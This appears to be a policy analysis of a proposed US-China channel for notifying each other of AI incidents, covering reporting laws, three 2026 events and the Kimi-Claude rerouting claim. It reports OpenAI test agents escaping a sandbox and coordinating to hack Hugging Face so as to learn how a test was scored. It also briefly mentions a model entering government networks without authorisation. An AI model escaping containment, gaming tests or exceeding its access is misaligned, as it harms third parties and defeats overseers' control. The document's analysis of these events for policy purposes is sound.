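Severity is easier to define. Under one category in the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, companies must report incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little new from a report on harm of that size. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the understanding of a risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. They were writing about companies and their regulators, but the objection is at least as strong between states, since China would not need a special channel to learn of a blackout in an American city.

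Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, a state must give notice when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI. Radiation drifts with the wind and neighbours can measure it, whereas an AI agent with internet access can reach any country at once, or none, so an official could honestly say that almost any online incident "may" cross a border.

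The Fudan University researchers gave the risk of mistaken retaliation as the reason for having a channel at all. There is a nuclear precedent here too, a 1971 promise by the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it means that neither side has to know the cause before notifying the other. Judging the risk of mistaken retaliation is hard, because the sender must guess how the event looks to the other government, which depends on the state of relations. An odd failure in a Chinese port would attract little suspicion in a quiet month but a great deal during a crisis over Taiwan.

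Three events of 2026 show how much the results of these four tests can differ. Neither government has adopted any of the tests, so applying them here is only illustrative, and some of the results are debatable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a leading website where developers share open models. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out of that environment and sought material that would help them cheat on the test.

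*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, is the fullest independent account. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had at first described them as looking for solutions. In both accounts, no human ordered the attack.

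The order in which people learned of the attack matters more for a notification rule. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also says that the company reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and on 20 July it connected this activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. The public learned of the connection on 21 July.

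Two people gave Reuters a different timeline, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. They said OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post, that one of its agents was the source. Wijk and colleagues cannot settle the matter because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of theirs. OpenAI's chronology is detailed but comes from the company with most to lose, and the other version rests on unnamed sources. The four-day difference would matter a great deal under a duty to warn "promptly", which would have to specify whether the duty begins when a company suspects something or when it is sure.

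The White House knew of the incident by 23 July, when an official said that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington and expected to meet officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and Bessent's Treasury, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). No official quoted in these reports links the incident to the proposal Bessent made eight weeks later, and the idea of a channel was already circulating in May.

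This was clearly an accident involving loss of control, but it falls well short on severity. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage appears to have been limited, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report it under the state laws. It was probably an incident in the OECD's terms, because it harmed a company's property, but hardly a serious one.

The effects across borders are uncertain. The known victim was American, but the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI said it was telling directly without naming them publicly. Chinese developers publish many of their open models on Hugging Face, so China had some interest in the site's security.

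The attack could have been mistaken for a deliberate one. For five days the public knew that an autonomous agent had attacked a company, but not whose agent it was. If the agents had expected to find what they wanted on a Chinese company's servers, investigators there might have traced the attack to machines run by a leading American AI developer. China would have found it hard to believe a rival government's explanation that a test had got out of hand, especially if the explanation came after the accusation.

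### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance and code-breaking agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure.

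AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. Models have found so many flaws in widely used software that organisations are rushing repairs, and rushed repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such a repair. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm that the use of AI leads to "indirectly", so one could argue that the outage qualifies, though few people would have had such a case in mind when they read the September texts.

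The incident clearly meets the severity test, at least for the grounding of flights. It probably also meets the cross-border test, because airlines, Microsoft and Apple serve customers in many countries. It does not meet the cause test, because the authorities found neither an attack nor an AI system out of control.

There was a high risk that Americans would mistakenly blame China for the outages, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China was unlikely to mistake American outages for an attack on itself, which is the risk people usually discuss. A channel on which each government reports incidents involving its own models would not have helped much, because China would have had nothing to report. The Americans would have needed a way to ask a question, or to tell Beijing that several systems had failed, that the cause was still unknown and that no one was accusing China. The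 agreed term "communication channel" is broad enough to allow this.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and state secrets private, and reported them to the US government. On 5 December 2026 the companies issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

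Earlier discoveries of this kind had been made public immediately. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Chinese cryptographers could read about both on the same day as everyone else.

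December's unpublished findings were more sensitive. Britain's cybersecurity agency said they concerned cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). American officials urged a faster move to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

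This case fits the cause test worst, because the companies found weaknesses and told their government, without any malfunction or misuse. It has done no known harm, but in the OECD's terms it looks like a serious hazard, because someone who found the same weaknesses could plausibly use them to do great damage.

If the weaknesses are in methods used around the world, the potential effects cross borders more completely than in either of the other cases. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). The risk of a false alarm is low for now, since there is no event to misread. But a detailed warning would carry an unusual risk, because it would show China how to read other people's secrets.

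### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Hugging Face break-in | November outages | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: accident or misuse of AI | Yes | No, or only indirectly | No |
| Severity: serious harm done | No | Yes | Not so far, though the potential harm is great |
| Effects across borders | Uncertain | Probably | Yes, if the affected methods are in use abroad |
| Risk of being mistaken for an attack | High while the source was unknown | High, with China as the suspect | Low |

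A rule based only on severity would cover the outages, in which AI played the smallest part, but not the break-in. A rule based only on cause would do the reverse. Neither rule would cover the cryptographic weaknesses, which could turn out to matter most.

Governments have already combined tests in the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks. A state must report an event if at least two of four things are true: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread internationally, and it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the United States and China also required a warning when two tests were met, the break-in would qualify because of its cause and the risk of a mistake, and the outages would qualify because of their severity and the risk of a mistake. The cryptographic weaknesses would qualify only if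 potential harm counted towards severity. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could cause it, and the two governments would have to decide whether to include hazards.

A two-out-of-four rule would also require warnings about some events that have little to do with AI, as the outages show. Negotiators could require evidence that an AI system was involved, but during the outages people were still trying to find that out. The 1971 wording suggests a better solution, which is to include serious unexplained events and let the sender correct the report later. A false alarm would cause the two governments some embarrassment, but I think that is acceptable if such calls stay rare enough for the other side to take them seriously.

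There is no known report that the United States privately notified China of any of the three events. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because governments often keep such messages secret. The break-in took place two months before the channel was agreed, and there is no sign that the channel was open in time for the other two events. China could follow the break-in through the companies' own announcements. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, after two of Anthropic's models refused to read logs full of real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Because the model's weights are open, Hugging Face could run it without sending the logs to Z.ai. Beijing could learn that the cryptographic weaknesses existed from the public statement of 5 December.

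## How a government would learn of an incident

Private companies knew about the break-in at Hugging Face and the cryptographic weaknesses before any government did. Companies will usually know first, because they build and run the models and keep the records of what the models do. Before one government can warn the other, a company has to notice the incident and decide to report it. The report then has to reach a national agency, officials have to work out what it means, and a senior official has to agree to tell a rival country.

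A developer may be slow to recognise that its own model caused an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face saw more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but the company limited METR's outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaving models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some of those models had got past an organisation's security controls.

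As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such escapes. Meta reported incidents of its own later in the summer. As KQED points out, other developers, including the Chinese ones, may have had incidents that they haven't disclosed.

### What American companies must report

For most of 2026, AI companies could choose whether to tell the federal government anything. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*. National security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Such a review can show officials what a model can do, but it won't alert them when something goes wrong. A model may also misbehave inside the company months before any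 official has seen it.

In late September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said developers would still have to make the commitments more specific.

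There may now also be a binding federal duty to report. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says that on 9 October the White House ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately and to fix them. The order reportedly followed the discovery that an Anthropic model had entered government networks without authorisation. AiSeek is a news aggregator, which is weak evidence for so large a change. Even if its account is right, the administration has not specified penalties, so it is unclear how officials would deal with a company that reported late or not at all.

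The clearest duties are in state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both cover developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as any of four things:

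- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. California uses much the same definition. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Later that month OpenAI asked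 California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A developer in California must tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows only 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by prolonging an internal inquiry.

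The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would cost any such company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits may worry companies more. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that its poor security had made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to improve their security, but also a reason not to report an incident when the law doesn't clearly require it.

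### Whether state reports reach Washington

State officials may forward a report to the federal government but don't have to. Under the text of California's SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" reports to federal agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York leaves the decision to its new office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither state sets a deadline for forwarding reports.

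The public does not know whether California has ever forwarded a report. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, and their annual summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, will be anonymized. A developer could also report directly to a federal agency under the 24-hour rule, which allows it to notify any law enforcement body with jurisdiction.

Federal legislation could reverse this order. Both states may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Reports would then go to the federal government first, except that New York would receive copies at the same time.

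Congress had three major AI proposals before it on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which would give companies and states an obvious federal office to inform. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see trouble for themselves. That would probably save more time than a shorter deadline for written reports.

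### What Chinese operators must report

China has required much faster reporting since 1 November 2025, but under rules written for cybersecurity. They apply to "network operators", which include almost any company that runs an online service in China. *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's English translation, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a technical fault or a natural disaster. An AI agent wiping a company's database would count if the damage were serious enough, even if nobody understood why the agent had done it.

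China's rules divide incidents into four levels, and operators must report the top three, from "relatively major" upwards, according to Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025). Incidents at the highest level include a leak of more than 100 million personal records or direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million), according to CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents*. The damage threshold in the American state laws is roughly 70 times that amount.

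An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, explained the deadlines in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a published question-and-answer session:

- Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the regulator for their sector and the police. In the two most serious classes of incident, that regulator has another half hour to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.
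- Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace offices, which have one more hour to tell the CAC about the most serious incidents.
- Other operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the CAC, which again has one hour to pass on the most serious cases.

Operators can report by calling 12387, online, through WeChat, by email or by fax. If they don't yet know the cause, they can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. They must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Operators who report late, falsely or not at all face heavier penalties if serious harm results. Those who took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment.

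China has few reporting duties specific to AI. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to report illegal content and users who break the law, but set no deadline in hours. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time but sets no detailed duties, according to Allcom's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Demands Faster Incident Reporting From Companies*. If a Chinese laboratory caught a model deceiving its developers and no network was damaged, the laboratory would probably not have to report it under the 2025 rules.

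| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | China, cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models | Network operators in China |
| What they report | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic damage involving a model | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic damage involving a model | Serious harm to networks, systems or data |
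| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Sector regulator and police, the body's own cyberspace office, or the provincial CAC |
| National government | May receive the report, with no deadline | May receive the report, with no deadline | Receives the most serious cases within another 30 to 60 minutes |
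| Penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Set by existing law, and heavier if serious harm results |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the United States because it compares American laws on AI with a Chinese law on cybersecurity. The closest American equivalent of the Chinese rules is a 2022 federal act that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, once a final rule is in force.

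### Making sense of a report

A quick report is of limited use if the agency that receives it can't judge it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which officials with power lack the skills to test models and the experts who could do it have little power.

In Washington, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it can't compel them to hand over records after an incident. It is also politically weak. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the office to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The NSA has far more influence and strong technical staff.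 The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The right office to assess a report would therefore depend on the kind of incident, and nobody has settled who would choose the office.

Where to report an incident is clearer in China than in the United States, but Asia Society finds that China also lacks a body with the authority to judge the risks of frontier models. The CAC might learn within hours that a payment network had failed, but need days to find out whether the AI agent involved was likely to fail elsewhere.

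### Two incidents by the clock

Suppose a Californian company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent escapes the company's control, enters a hospital group's network and corrupts medication records, and several patients are hurt. The company takes nine days to realise that its agent was responsible, which is how long OpenAI took in the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI's own chronology.

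This is a critical safety incident because a loss of control has injured people. If the danger is over by the time the company finds out, it has 15 more days, until day 24, to tell California. Suppose the state then takes one day to forward the report and federal officials take two to assess it and decide what to do. Washington could notify Beijing on day 27, almost four weeks after the agent escaped. If patients were still in danger when the company found out, the 24-hour rule would move the notice up to day 13. Under New York's 72-hour rule, Washington could send it on day 15. The three days for officials are only a guess, and no law limits how long they can take, so there is no latest date for the notice.

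A company that chooses to report an incident can inform the government much faster. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the break-in, according to a spokesperson quoted by KQED, although California did not require a report. The White House knew within three days of OpenAI making the connection and within 12 days of the first intrusion.

Suppose an AI agent at a large payments company in China deletes part of the company's database, and shops in several provinces can't take payments. The company notices at once. If the system counts as critical infrastructure and the incident is in one of the two most serious classes, the CAC should know within 90 minutes. The limit for an ordinary operator is five hours. The first report might mention only a failed database, and details of the agent's role might follow as much as a day later. If Chinese officials also took two days to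 assess the case and decide whether to notify the United States, Beijing could send a notice explaining the agent's role about three days after the failure. It could send a notice of an unexplained outage the same day.

This timetable depends on the company rating the incident correctly in the first hours, when it may not know how large the losses will be. If the company chose the lowest reportable level, the report might go no further than the province or the sector regulator.

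China's advantage also depends heavily on who is harmed. If the payments company's agent had damaged a hospital in California but no Chinese systems, the company would probably have had no duty to report, because the rules cover harm to networks and its effects on China. The company might take nine days to discover what had happened, as in the American example, and then lawfully tell nobody. Yet this is the kind of incident the United States would most want to be warned about.

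### A stranger with an open-weight model

All of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. If someone outside the company runs its open-weight model on their own machines, the company may never learn of an incident involving it.

The American state laws don't require a report from someone who only runs a published model, or who removes its safeguards with a small amount of extra training. New York, for example, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and neither person meets that definition. The model's maker must report incidents involving its own models, but only if it discovers them. If the model is below the computing threshold, California encourages a report but doesn't require one. New York's law formally covers any large model operating in the state, including one from a Chinese laboratory,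 though the state would probably struggle to collect a fine in China.

China's rules leave a similar gap. They require network operators to report incidents but only "encourage" other organisations and individuals to do so. A criminal will not report, and a hobbyist may not know that their agent has entered someone else's system.

If someone runs a model on rented computing power, the cloud company might notice something odd, but none of these rules requires it to monitor its customers' models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and alter countless open models, many of them developed abroad.

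The first report would most likely come from a victim. A Chinese power company would have to report a serious attack within an hour, and an American one might call the FBI. The victim could say what the attacker had done and might guess from the speed that software was doing it. Hugging Face worked out that much on its own in July, but it learned whose model was responsible only because OpenAI had records of the test and came forward. If an open-weight model were running on an unknown person's machine, the attacker might have the only records.

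## The claim that Kimi passed Chinese data to Anthropic

In May, Bessent had said that China wanted to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In an interview with "The Axios Show" released on 3 October, he gave another reason, saying of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that he cited an incident in which a Chinese model, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He described this as one of the developments that "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology".

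Kimi is a family of models from Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing. Moonshot runs Kimi as an online service and publishes the weights of some versions, including Kimi K3, which it announced in July. Anthropic makes the Claude models and does not offer them in China. Most of this episode concerns Claude Opus, which ranks below the company's Fable and Mythos models.

Bessent seems to have gone further in the interview than Brown's article suggests. In *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 張 (2026) writes that Bessent said Kimi sometimes sent Anthropic weapons plans of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and that the Chinese had woken up in the past 60 days. The report paraphrases him in Chinese, so his English may have been less definite. "Sensitive Chinese data" is also Brown's wording, not Bessent's.

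### What Anthropic reported

Brown's article links the claim to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published on 10 September. In it, the company's Threat Intelligence team describes misuse of Claude that it had disrupted since December 2025, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. The Moonshot case comes near the end, among the accusations of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs.

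According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Opus, through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged five or six requests a day, about what an ordinary user might send, which may be why Moonshot needed so many accounts.

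Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. It particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic withholds this reasoning and sends back a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot's distillation, but does not say how many contained customers' requests. The figure of almost 300,000 is therefore a better guide to the scale of the rerouting, though it covers only ten days.

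The company gives two examples of the sensitive material it received. In one, a user with probable links to the PLA uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. In the other, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese firms.

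Anthropic says the engineer "had no way of knowing" where the requests were going, but elsewhere in the same case it says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. The second statement is safer because Anthropic could see what reached Claude but not necessarily what Moonshot had told its users.

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of much the same thing. The requests that DeepSeek allegedly relayed included some from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police, and others that exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

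### Where Bessent's version differs

If Anthropic's description is accurate, Bessent was right that sensitive Chinese data had reached the company and that some of it had a military connection. But Moonshot's service sent the data, not the model. The service forwarded requests that customers had meant for Kimi "instead of processing them using Kimi", in Anthropic's words. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that an AI system escaped control or decided to contact a foreign company. People at Moonshot would have had to set up the forwarding and obtain the accounts.

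The claim about weapons plans is harder to check. Neither of Anthropic's examples from the Moonshot case involves weapons plans, though one involves sensitive camera footage from outside a military building. The company's report has a separate section on people who used Claude to develop conventional weapons, and Bessent may have confused the two cases. He may also have known more than Anthropic published, because the company shares intelligence with the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate, but that would not fit well with his remark, as 張 reports it, that the information was now public.

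Bessent also seems to have conflated the rerouting with distillation. 張 reports him as saying that Kimi sends data back through distillation, but distillation moves the valuable material from Claude to Moonshot. The customers' secrets reached Anthropic because, according to Anthropic, Moonshot used live conversations as a source of training data. A Chinese company could distil Claude without exposing any customers by writing the questions itself.

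His remark that Kimi thinks it is Claude has two simple explanations. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn to give Claude's name as its own. And some people who thought they were asking Kimi which model it was may have been talking to Claude.

### The replies from Moonshot and Beijing

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the accusations. It also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, as acknowledging that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. Klein objected to distillation without permission.

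In its public statements, the Chinese government responds to the charge of distillation, which was already a diplomatic dispute before Anthropic published its report. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies in a joint notice, and alleged that Beijing probably knew what they were doing. China's embassy in Washington called the charge a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to 愛傳媒's *川習會前夕美中AI戰升溫 貝森特嗆中國「永遠不可能超越美國」* (2026). On 10 September the Commerce Ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law.

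Those replies do not address the claim about customers' data. 观察者网's *美財长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha about Bessent's October interview, presented the ministry's old rebuttal alongside his new remarks. It quoted what he said about distillation and about Kimi identifying itself as Claude, but omitted what he said about the data and the PLA.

Privately, Chinese officials seem to have taken the data claim seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who said the CAC, China's internet regulator, was investigating both companies. According to Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), CAC officials visited the companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was. Beijing reportedly feared that the companies had exposed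 military, police and business data to the Americans and broken Chinese data security rules.

Sputnik, a Russian state agency, was repeating Western press reports, so its article does not independently confirm the investigation. The details are still plausible. Military, police and business data are the kinds of Chinese material in Anthropic's examples, which suggests that the CAC started from the company's report. The CAC has not publicly announced any findings.

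Outside researchers would struggle to determine whether Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges. They can download and test an open-weight Kimi model, but its weights contain no record of which model answered a customer in July. As 林 points out, finding that out requires knowing how the service was built and having records of how it handled requests. Moonshot has those records, and Anthropic has the requests that reached Claude. Anthropic competes with Moonshot for customers, which is a reason for caution about its account, but the detail it gives and the reported investigation make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the whole claim.

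### A leak, and not a show of strength

The rerouting was technically ordinary. Many apps pass their users' requests to a model that another company runs, and their makers often disclose this. A translation app or a customer service chatbot could have leaked the same camera footage in the same way. The alleged secrecy, the false accounts and the sensitivity of the data made this case unusual.

For the Chinese authorities, the incident was mainly a security failure, and it began before Moonshot forwarded anything. Someone with probable links to the PLA had put surveillance footage into a commercial chatbot, and an engineer had pasted in live passwords. Moonshot then allegedly sent the material abroad. If so, it forwarded the requests deliberately, even if nobody there looked at their contents.

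None of this shows that Kimi is powerful. If anything, it reflects well on Claude, since Moonshot apparently valued Claude's answers enough to obtain them through thousands of false accounts. Moonshot may have wanted to give its customers better answers, collect more training data, or reduce the load on its own overloaded computers. Anthropic's account directly supports the training data motive and contains nothing about the other two.

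Chinese officials could still have learned from the episode that a single company can collect military, police and commercial secrets simply because people find its chatbot useful. That power comes from people's dependence on the service, so a company with a fairly weak model would also have it if many people trusted the model.

The choice of companies to investigate also suggests that Beijing was worried about the leak. The regulator investigated the two companies that had allegedly sent Chinese customers' conversations abroad. Alibaba's campaign was not the focus, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Yet Anthropic had accused Alibaba of by far the largest distillation campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, a figure that Reuters also reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting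 its Claude models* (2026). If officials had mainly been alarmed by the abilities that Chinese models were gaining, Alibaba would have been the obvious company to investigate first.

### Whether it changed minds in Beijing

The timing gives Bessent's inference some support. Anthropic published on 10 September, the New York talks took place ten days later, and news of the investigation came out on 22 September, all within the 60 days he mentioned. Bessent had also just spent hours with He Lifeng, and may have heard things in private that Chinese officials would not say in public. Brown reports that the two men discussed AI agents that escape control, and cyber or biological attacks by non-state actors.

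But Xi had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May, and by July the two governments were planning talks for September. The leak cannot explain either decision, because Anthropic had not yet made it public. At most, it made Chinese negotiators more receptive to a warning system during the talks.

Any change over the summer also has a rival explanation. In August, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was increasingly worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos and other American models, which it saw as potential offensive weapons, according to UNN's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі*. This fear was about the power of AI, as Bessent said, but the AI was American. The fear predated Anthropic's report, and the claim about Kimi isn't needed to explain it.

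Brown mentions a third Chinese worry, largely unrelated to the other two. In September, China's spy chief warned that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. A government with that worry might want tighter control over AI at home whether or not it wanted a channel to Washington.

No Chinese official has said on the record that the Kimi episode changed the government's view of AI. Chinese officials say little about such things, so their silence is weak evidence that it did not. The reported investigation is good evidence that the episode alarmed a regulator, but much weaker evidence that it changed China's position in the talks. The only named source for that claim is Bessent, who had an interest in presenting China as newly persuaded.

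### "80%, 90% as powerful"

Bessent told Axios more broadly that many Chinese open models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and came "without guardrails". Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In April he had put the American lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). On 8 September he said that China could never overtake the United States by distillation, which he compared to a student copying another's homework and being unable to get a better mark than the original.

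These statements can all be true, partly because the meaning of "80%" depends on the test, and Bessent did not name one. Suppose an American model solves 90 of 100 test problems and a Chinese one solves 75. The Chinese model is 83% as good by that measure, but it fails two and a half times as often. On a harder test, the American model might solve 40 problems and the Chinese model 10, which would make the Chinese model 25% as good.

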